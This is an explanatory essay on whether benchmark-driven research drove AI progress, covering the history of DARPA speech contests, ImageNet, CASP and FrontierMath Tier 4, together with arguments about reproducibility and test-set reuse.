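# Does Benchmark-Driven Selection of Research Problems Drive AI Progress?

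## What does it mean for benchmarks to choose research problems?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed task, with a fixed dataset and a numerical score, that researchers use to compare methods. Researchers have organised much of the field around such tests since the late 1980s. People who work on speech recognition, translation, image classification and, more recently, general-purpose language models try to beat the best published score on a shared test. The results influence which methods others adopt and which problems attract funding. Many in the field think this practice is the main cause of AI's progress. Sceptics think it played a smaller part, by helping researchers pick the best ideas from earlier, less directed research. The disagreement matters in practice because it affects whether researchers should expect the same approach to work on problems that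 are new or hard to score.

### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test sets, a metric, and a public ranking called a leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s. The problem is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

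A team may use the training images however it likes but may use the test images only for scoring, because a program that had memorised the 60,000 training digits would get all of them right and might still fail on new ones. The metric is the share of test images that the program gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that this share estimates the program's average error on an endless supply of digits from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is sound if the test images played no part in building the program, they are independent draws from that source, and there are enough of them.

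Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces it as it stood on 2 February 1999. Some of its rows, with the error rate turned into a count of misread digits:

| Method | Test error | Misread, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (copy the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% | 500 |
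| Support vector machine (fits a boundary between classes with the widest margin) | 1.1% | 110 |
| LeNet-5, a neural network | 0.95% | 95 |
| LeNet-5, trained with distorted copies of the digits added | 0.8% | 80 |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined, also with distorted copies | 0.7% | 70 |

The last two rows differ by ten misread digits. A system with a true error rate of 0.8% would typically misread between 70 and 90 of 10,000 digits by chance, so this difference is weak evidence about which system is better. The gap between 1,200 and 110 errors is too large to be explained by chance. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 misread digits, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

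Anyone who had the data could change a network slightly, retrain it, score it again, and keep the change if it made fewer errors. Researchers call this hill-climbing. They need only a score that comes back quickly, and can do it without a committee or a theory of handwriting.

The table also omits computing time and the number of examples a method needs before it works. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of the field, point out that early machine learning papers often printed a "learning curve", which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced it. A method that learns well from a few hundred digits looks mediocre in such a table, even though its learning curve would look good. Researchers who know that readers will see only the table have less reason to work on such methods.

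### From measuring results to choosing problems

"Benchmarks choose research problems" is shorthand for funders, reviewers, employers and researchers looking at benchmark scores when they decide what to fund, publish and staff. Benchmark-driven selection is the sum of those decisions.

Benchmarks often begin as casual choices. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, a history of benchmarking as competition, describe how a team picks a dataset because it is available or convenient. If the team's paper does well, later teams have to use the same data to show that they have improved on it, and the dataset becomes a standard. Researchers also borrow datasets from other domains because building new ones is expensive. Orr and Kang cite a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers were borrowed this way. In such cases, researchers started with existing data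 and worked on a problem it allowed them to study.

Peer review adds to the pressure to pursue benchmark scores. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score (the best result so far on a recognised benchmark) gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. One language researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) described the typical author's immediate goal as "to get another 2%". The study's interviewees regarded higher scores as the only result that reviewers accept without further justification. *Position* (2026), a conference paper arguing that ideas should be central to machine learning research, adds that rewards for top scores favour laboratories with large budgets for data and computing. Small groups then have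 less reason to test simple ideas about why a method works.

The evidence on careers is thinner and consists of researchers' accounts of the incentives they feel rather than hiring records. Koch and Peterson reason that when publication depends on the top score, the safest choice for a young scientist is to make a small improvement to the leading method. Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had done this early on, applying a fashionable method to a new task as a hedge against riskier projects. One, by then in mid-career, was happy to leave improving benchmark scores to graduate students.

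Companies publicly compete on the same benchmark scores. Orr and Kang recount that when Google introduced its Gemini models, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and announced the best result to date on 30. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, technology executives quote shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Companies also help write the tests. Citing earlier work, Koch and Peterson report that industry and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks used across the field.

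If scores steer effort this strongly, problems without a score should tend to languish. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that goals with a benchmark often become achievable through sustained optimisation, while the inability of AI systems to keep learning over long periods may persist partly because it has no strong benchmark. But the benchmark may be missing because nobody yet understands the problem well enough to write one. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what benchmark-driven AI misses, quotes a blunter view from the machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht, who likens the field to a vast search process that fixes on goals where hill-climbing is possible and ignores the rest.

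### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who praise benchmarks may mean that benchmarks measure progress, speed up work on a problem somebody has already chosen, or lead the field to the right problems. The Netflix Prize shows how one of these claims can be true when another is false.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' star ratings of films 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings and kept roughly three million secret. It used half of the secret ratings to update a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so nobody could win by tuning a system to the leaderboard. This was a careful way to measure how well a program predicted ratings.

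The contest also seems to have sped up progress. Netflix's engineers had struggled to improve their system, and the contest drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. One team passed the 10% mark in June 2009. Nobody tested whether another approach, such as spending the same prize money on a closed research group, would have been as fast, but progress was clearly fast.

It is much less clear whether rating prediction was the right problem. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because it judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering. Netflix had also begun streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, paused and abandoned, which made their star ratings less important. A defender of the contest can reply that it led to years of academic work on recommendation, as *Datasets* notes, and that a company's product plans are a poor test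 of a research problem's worth. That reply is reasonable, but it is an argument about value, which leaderboard results cannot settle.

Each claim also needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can check a measurement by collecting new test data. To check whether benchmarks speed up research, they need to compare similar problems with and without a benchmark, or the years before and after one appeared. The claim about choosing the right problems is the hardest to test, because it depends on what the same people would have found had they worked on something else. Rising scores are direct evidence only for the first claim. The Max Planck Institute essay, though favorable to benchmarks, concedes that their success is more an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson.

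### How the practice took hold

Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of how AI research came to depend on benchmark scores. They divide the history into an era of symbolic AI (1956 to 1987), a benchmarking era (1987 to 2011) and a deep learning era (2012 to 2021). They draw on archival documents, 45 long interviews with people in universities, companies and government, and about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. The paper counts start six years after the shift to benchmarking, which is the change they most want to explain, so their account of that shift depends on documents and people's memories, including those of officials who had introduced the new system. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about its claims on motives and credit, but less so about the sequence of events.

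AI got its name and its first programme at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, but its founders disagreed about how to build it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human problem-solving, John McCarthy favoured formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. They had no agreed way of finding out who was right. Their main patron, the US military research agency now called DARPA, had a policy of funding people rather than projects, and from 1963 it gave a few elite groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s judged the work at meetings by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

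Shared tests did exist on a small scale. In the early 1960s, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs mailed a set of 1,800 characters handwritten by 50 people to anyone who would pay for the copying and postage. Orr and Kang describe one published method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and a colleague reproduced it on their own data, its accuracy was 19.6%. One of the inventors then trained the method on 40 of the 50 writers and tested it on the other ten, probably the first documented split between training and test data. But the practice did not spread, and most of AI kept relying on demonstrations.

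Funders lost patience in stages. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior figure at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and American funding for the subject largely stopped until the mid-1980s. Expert systems, programs that reason from rules specialists write by hand, then boomed. They worked on narrow tasks but failed, sometimes absurdly, on broad ones such as medical diagnosis. By the late 1980s start-ups were closing, and funders had stopped giving unconditional grants.

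DARPA responded by paying for measured results. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a speech recognition contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first round in 1987. The two entrants were a Carnegie Mellon University team with a system of hand-written rules and the company BBN with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words are likely to have produced which sounds. The statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won by a wide margin.

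Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea, while other accounts credit Wayne. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time, because only strict evaluation answered Pierce's charge of glamour and deceit. The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, in which many teams work on one task with shared training data, hidden test data and automatic scoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a neutral body, ran the evaluations. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Yet people who had objected to official tests were soon scoring their own systems every hour, and some groups joined without any DARPA money.

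At this stage, officials picked problems for their military or commercial use and relied on scores only to choose among methods. Scores began to shape the choice of problems as the practice spread beyond DARPA's control. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of small datasets online, and machine learning researchers quickly adopted it because it let them compare their results with earlier ones. Annual contests in text retrieval began in 1992. Conferences started running their own competitions, and corporate sponsors followed.

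Even so, for two decades research was judged on more than accuracy. Journal editors asked for theory and for comparisons with human learning, and Koch and Peterson's publication counts show several families of methods becoming popular in turn. That changed after 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. From 2013, papers on deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, multiplied while the number of papers on other approaches stayed flat. Influence over the research agenda also shifted to companies. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

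Language researchers who lived through the change describe it similarly but date it later. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 of them between November 2022 and May 2023. The senior ones recalled "patient money" from DARPA, a community so small that everybody knew each other, and demonstrations that succeeded if they astonished the audience. Many dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some thought this happened because the field had grown too large to judge work by personal acquaintance. One pointed to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted metrics every year.

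The participants disagreed sharply about whether the change had helped. Some missed the earlier willingness to take risks and complained that ideas that didn't score well immediately, including neural networks, had gone unfunded. Others were glad to be rid of techniques that people had admired for their elegance but that didn't work, and one said that comparing results had "really brought people together". The interviewers found some participants through other people's recommendations, so the sample can't show how common either view is.

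Scholars are divided in the same way. Koch and Peterson argue that AI progressed most dramatically after it gave up its autonomy to outside funders and narrow tests, and largely because it did. If so, AI is a counterexample to the belief that science needs free exploration. Lotfi and colleagues agree that benchmarks succeeded, but argue that they exploited the results of earlier exploration. They deny that this success is evidence that benchmarks will work for questions such as whether an AI system is safe.

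## What has benchmark-driven research achieved?

Speech recognition, image classification, protein structure prediction and research mathematics have each had a shared test with a numerical score. In all four fields, scores improved from poor to about as good as the test could measure. This took about thirty years in speech recognition and fourteen months in mathematics.

### Speech recognition

Entrants in the DARPA evaluations had to turn recordings into text. The usual metric is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the program's transcript with a human one, counts the words the program got wrong, left out or added, and divides by the number of words in the human transcript. For example, TIMIT, a speech collection that grew out of a 1986 DARPA programme, includes the ten-word sentence "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." A program that prints "oil" for "oily" and drops "that"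 makes two errors, a rate of 20%. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

Early material such as TIMIT was modest. According to *Datasets*, the first version of TIMIT came out on a CD-ROM in December 1988 and held about five hours of speech, with 630 people reading ten sentences each. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments. As programs improved, the organisers of the evaluations moved to harder recordings, first of newspaper text read aloud, then of broadcast news, and then of telephone calls between strangers. Because the recordings changed, no single curve runs from 1987 to the present.

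The best long-term record of scores comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations recorded in the early 1990s. In 1995 a strong IBM system got about 43% of the words wrong. By 2004 IBM had cut the error rate to about 15%, and in 2016 and 2017 Microsoft and IBM reported rates between 5% and 6%, close to what they measured for professional transcribers. The test calls changed between 1995 and 2004, so the first figure is only roughly comparable with the others. Company laboratories made the last part of the improvement with deep neural networks, still testing their systems on calls from NIST's 2000 evaluation.

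Speech recognition developed using shared data, and Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft now all sell products that take dictation or spoken commands. *Datasets* adds that these companies train on private data, and that no major open benchmark could now support a competitive system.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is gloomier about the 1987 contest, saying that the victory of "dumb" statistics over state-of-the-art AI helped bring on a 25-year funding winter. That may describe what happened to hand-written rules, but it fits speech research badly, since DARPA was paying for speech evaluations during those years. *Datasets* also places the funding winter in the mid-1980s, before the contest.

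### ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and found candidate pictures through search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries then checked whether each picture matched its category.

The annual contest built on this collection used 1,000 of the categories. A program had to name the object in a photograph and could make five guesses. The main metric, top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. Guessing at random gives an error of 99.5%. The categories include 118 breeds of dog, such as the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, partly because vision researchers at the time wanted to work on telling many similar things apart.

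The winner of the ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an eight-layer neural network, later called AlexNet, and scored 15.3%. The runner-up scored 26.2%. The Toronto team used some extra ImageNet pictures for that entry. Without them its error was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

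The runner-up scored no better than the previous year's winner, which suggests that the older approach, in which researchers hand-designed the visual features a program should look for, was running out of easy improvements. Deep networks then took over the contest, and the lowest error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, the contest's last year. For comparison, one researcher who practised on the categories and then labelled a sample of the test photographs got about 5% wrong.

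Few people need a program that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The trained network was more useful, because practitioners with other tasks could adjust it using a smaller set of pictures. The initial training on ImageNet is called pre-training. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) lists among the decade's results that medical technologists without specialist training can now mark anomalies in diagnostic images. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether a gain on ImageNet reliably brings a gain on other pictures.

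### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, the molecular biophysicist John Moult and colleagues have run CASP, a roughly biennial contest that tests how well entrants can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out or soon will, but have not yet published. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Since the answers are not yet public, entrants cannot tune their methods to them.

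CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They average the four percentages. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. The organisers have treated a score of around 90 as comparable with experimental results.

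Many proteins resemble one whose structure is known, and a program can use that structure as a template. The hardest targets have no such template. On these targets, the best group's median score stayed at or below about 40 from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time, with a system called AlphaFold, and scored close to 60. In 2020 its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets.

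This case has the clearest practical result of the four. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online for anyone to use, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Donoho describes CASP as three decades of gradual improvement, which ended when a rich company "deployed overwhelming computational resources" and took the credit. Scores on the easier targets did improve gradually, but the best scores on the hardest ones barely moved in the decade before AlphaFold, even though the contest had a well-defined task, blind scoring, public data and capable entrants. So a good benchmark can run for ten years without producing the advance its organisers want. When the advance did come, CASP let biologists see within weeks how large it was. The scores don't show what broke the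 plateau or where DeepMind's methods came from.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch released the first three tiers in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. It soon needed harder ones, so for Tier 4, mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks on small research projects in their own specialities and reduced each project to a question whose answer a computer can check.

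In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model may reason at length and run short programs, but it must then submit code that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point, and there is no partial credit. The original tier had 50 problems, of which Epoch published two as samples and used 48 for scoring.

FrontierMath Tier 4 opened on 11 July 2025. The best score was then about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives a score of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini a few days later. The two figures differ by less than one problem on the 48-problem test. Epoch warned at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

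| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | 5 to 6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised, June 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised, June 2026 | 97.6% |

The test changed over the period these scores cover. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text to think, because they kept reaching the limit. A more serious problem was that many of the questions or their official answers were wrong. OpenAI noticed more errors than expected, and Epoch had two AI models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 of the original 50 problems were corrected and 7 were removed. Under the old version a model could reason correctly and still get no point, so the repairs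 probably explain some of the jump from 38% to 83%, though nobody has published a breakdown. They can't explain the rise from three problems to 18 within the original version, or from 83.0% to 97.6% within the revised one.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's report on GPT-5 Pro, explains that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 scored questions and that Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but it is some evidence against cheating. The pages on the revised version don't give separate scores for GPT-6 Astra on the two sets.

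OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private in the revised set. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too near the top for the test to distinguish between them.

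In the same period, AI systems began to settle open questions in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions in July, and new results on ten further problems in August. When OpenAI released Astra, it published a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by at most 186. The best bound had been 246 for over a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also reports advances from Anthropic and Google.

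Tier 4 measured an ability that was growing when these theorems were proved, but it didn't produce them, and nobody has shown that work aimed at Tier 4 did. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, also point out that companies announce their successes but seldom their failures, so the list of solved problems gives no success rate. To get one, they chose 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four solved none. No human had solved any of these problems, so 3% is remarkable, but it is far below 97.6%.

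### Why a shared score might speed up research

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, has given the most developed explanation of how benchmarks could produce results like these. He thinks machine learning moved quickly because its researchers adopted three habits together. They share their data, share code that lets a stranger rerun the whole experiment, and compete on public benchmarks, which he calls challenges. When all three are available online with almost no effort, he calls the result "frictionless reproducibility".

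The main effect is that researchers can build on each other's work faster. Under older customs, a researcher who wanted to repeat a published computation had to reconstruct it from the paper and any released files. Undocumented steps often stopped the attempt, and experienced researchers learned to distrust results from other laboratories. Donoho says that with shared data and code, the same researcher can run the experiment within minutes of hearing about it and start trying to improve the result. When thousands of people do this at once, they form what he calls a research exchange, in which each person starts from the best available work and shares a slightly better version for others to build on.

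Donoho supports the claim by looking at fields that have only two of the three habits. Where researchers share data and code but have no challenge, they explore a dataset and report what they find interesting, but no common task draws many of them to the same problem. Where there is data and a challenge but no shared code, as in the Netflix Prize and some of DARPA's contests in face and fingerprint recognition, competitors learn who won but not necessarily how. The winner may even have won through a lucky set of small adjustments. Much clinical research lacks shared data because patients' records are private, so outsiders can't test a method on them.

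Donoho admits he resisted the third habit. Statisticians had shared data for decades, but to them a "challenge" could mean finding an interesting view of a dataset. Reducing a research contribution to one number looked crude. He came to think the number was needed because it gives many people a reason to care about reproducing the same result.

A benchmark contest also seems to have helped a field outside AI, though the case is small. Chemists ran a contest called NUScon on reconstructing measurements from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules, when the instrument has recorded only part of the signal. All entrants worked on a common software platform, and the organisers ran every entry themselves. Donoho reports that the contest led laboratories to adopt methods that greatly shorten experiments.

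One of Donoho's examples in support of the theory also shows a weakness in it. Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, spread so fast that a biologist who wondered at one meeting whether to trust it said a few meetings later that nobody would take work seriously without it. Donoho looked at several competing packages and concluded that Seurat had won largely because it was easy to install and drew attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". Methods that are easy to copy can therefore spread whether or not they are good. In machine learning, the benchmark score is supposed to ensure that the ones that spread are also good.

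Donoho goes further and argues that the arrangement matters more than any particular method. He suggests that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, other techniques given the same money and attention could have improved in much the same way. He notes that contests had already brought programs using older techniques from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text. He also cites later work in which a more explainable design that used far fewer resources matched AlexNet's margin. The earlier contests are decent evidence that scores can rise without deep learning. The later design is weaker evidence, because its inventors knew what result they had to match and nobody had found the design in 2012.

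None of this evidence measures how much these habits speed up progress. Donoho says that progress "seems notably slower" where one of them is missing, and gives examples, but does not compare rates of progress across fields or account for differences in funding and computing power. The four cases also fit the theory imperfectly. ImageNet fits it best. The DARPA speech contests had shared data and scores and required entrants to explain their methods, but they took place long before anyone could rerun a rival's system in minutes. CASP had all three habits by Donoho's description, yet scores on its hardest problems stopped improving for a decade. Tier 4 has a secret test set, and its leading entrants are companies that don't share their code, yet its scores rose fastest.

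A defender of Donoho could say that the companies run the same loop internally, where thousands of employees share code and data, and that they started from methods the open community had developed. This argument seems plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any fast-moving field could then count as an example.

Researchers also use benchmarks differently now. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton recalls that language researchers used to propose a benchmark and then develop hundreds of models for it. Now a company builds one general model and runs it on hundreds of benchmarks. ImageNet was used in the older way, while Tier 4 is closer to one of the many tests run on a general model. Rising scores on Tier 4 are therefore weaker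 evidence that people were working on that test in particular.

### The field as a search process

Benjamin Recht's *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* tries to explain why the arrangement works. It was one of the replies that a journal printed alongside Donoho's article (*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, 2024). The reply likens the field to a genetic algorithm running in parallel. Recht (2025) later summed up its approach as drawing analogies to distributed optimisation, in which many computers search for the best solution to one problem at the same time.

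A genetic algorithm searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. It scores a population of candidates, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, sometimes combines parts of two good candidates, and scores the new generation. In Recht's analogy, the candidates are published methods, and leaderboard rankings determine which ones researchers build on. A research group downloads a leading method, alters it or adds a piece from another paper, and tests the result. Shared code makes methods easy to copy and shared data makes them easy to score, so the field can get through many generations in a year without anyone having to understand why a change helped.

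The analogy gives a reason to expect success on some problems and not others, because a search of this kind needs small changes that produce small, visible gains. Word error rate is ideal because a program that gets one more word in a hundred right scores slightly better. A single hard theorem is a poor target because an almost correct proof scores zero, just as a hopeless one does. Tier 4 partly avoids this by pooling dozens of problems, so that a model can improve its score by solving one more. A search can also get stuck when no small change to the current best method helps, which may explain the flat years in CASP. If the field favours problems that allow hill-climbing, as Recht believes, its record of success comes partly from its choice of problems.

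The comparison with a genetic algorithm is only an analogy, because researchers' changes are far from random. People read theory, have hunches and talk to each other, and a genetic algorithm has no equivalent of the Toronto team's decision to enter a kind of method that most of its competitors had dismissed. Recht admires the practice but complains that people in the field would rather devise more statistical tests than find out "why exactly this practice works so well". Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

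### Settling arguments and letting people in

Some of the gains are social. A score can end an argument that would otherwise go on for years. DARPA's first two speech contests ended the dispute between researchers who favored hand-written rules and those who favored statistics.

ImageNet did the same for neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher whom Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, remembers a good deal of stigma around deep learning, and says it began to fade only after a striking score on a test that most researchers knew well. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept the method, or might still not have accepted it. That is a guess, but the field did change quickly. Within two years, most of the leading ImageNet entries were networks of the same general kind as AlexNet. Wilson gives the sceptics credit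 for changing their minds when they saw the evidence, and says the field shouldn't take that willingness for granted.

People trusted the result because they could check it. The organisers hid the test labels and did the scoring, and other groups could train a similar network themselves. Doubters did not have to trust the Toronto team or accept its views about how the brain works.

Benchmarks also let little-known researchers gain recognition. In the 1960s and 1970s, a newcomer who wanted substantial funding for AI research had to belong to one of a few favoured laboratories. AlexNet, by contrast, came from a professor and two graduate students, and DeepMind was best known for game-playing programs when it first entered CASP. Donoho describes a contest to find groups of patients who respond differently to a drug, in which more than 100 competitors took part for a first prize of $30,000. Scores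 also seem to motivate people. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Donoho cites, observed that participants found even the earliest leaderboards compelling and would repeatedly adjust a model, submit it and check the result.

Competing for the top scores has become harder. Training a leading language model costs far more than a university group can pay, and the companies that hold the records on Tier 4 don't publish their code. Running a single model on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős problems at the full budget would cost $20,400. A graduate student can still test a good idea about mathematical reasoning on a smaller open model, but can't download the leading system, change one part and submit the new version.

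## Do higher scores mean progress beyond the benchmark?

A rising score shows that researchers have got better at one test, but not necessarily at recognising objects or writing software, and statistical theory gives a reason for doubt. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where anyone can score a model, change it and score it again. In theory, scores obtained this way should have stopped reflecting real ability. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and that count leaves out the trial runs behind each paper.

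### Why a reused test set should mislead

Theory handles one case well. Suppose researchers build k models without looking at the test set and then score all of them on the same n examples. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can push a score from the model's true error rate. The probability that one model's score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k models is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to d, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

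ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

The ImageNet test set that most researchers use has 50,000 pictures. For a million models and a 5% risk of failure, 2k/d is 40 million, and its natural logarithm is about 17.5. Dividing that by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.013. So with 95% probability, all million scores are within about 1.3 percentage points of their true values. For a single model, the formula gives 0.6 points. The possible error only about doubles for a million models because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of models.

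The guarantee holds only if the models are fixed before anyone sees a score. People who hill-climb on a leaderboard break that condition each time they keep a change because it raised the score. Part of the rise may have come from fitting quirks of those particular pictures, and the next model inherits that fit. The count k must then include every model people might have built in response to any possible sequence of scores, which is vastly more than the number they actually scored.

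In an extreme hypothetical case, an entrant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set scores close to 50%. The entrant reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, which makes each set very slightly better than chance on this test. The entrant then combines the 1,000 sets by taking a majority vote on each question. The combined entry scores about 60% on the test but would score 50% on new questions.

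*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that this kind of trick resembles the ordinary practice of combining several good models. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test examples. With 50,000 examples, that is around 10 percentage points for 500 models chosen using earlier test results, compared with 1 point for 500 models fixed in advance. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes one way to prevent this, which is to let people query the test data only through an algorithm that limits how much any answer reveals about individual examples. Users of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had no such protection.

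### What happened on new data

In 2019 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether the damage had occurred. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took pictures from Flickr that people had uploaded in about the same period, paid online workers to check them under the original instructions, and chose 10,000. For CIFAR-10 they made a set of 2,000. They then ran published models on both the old and the new pictures. Some of their ImageNet results, counting only a model's first guess, are:

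| Model | Original test set | New test set | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

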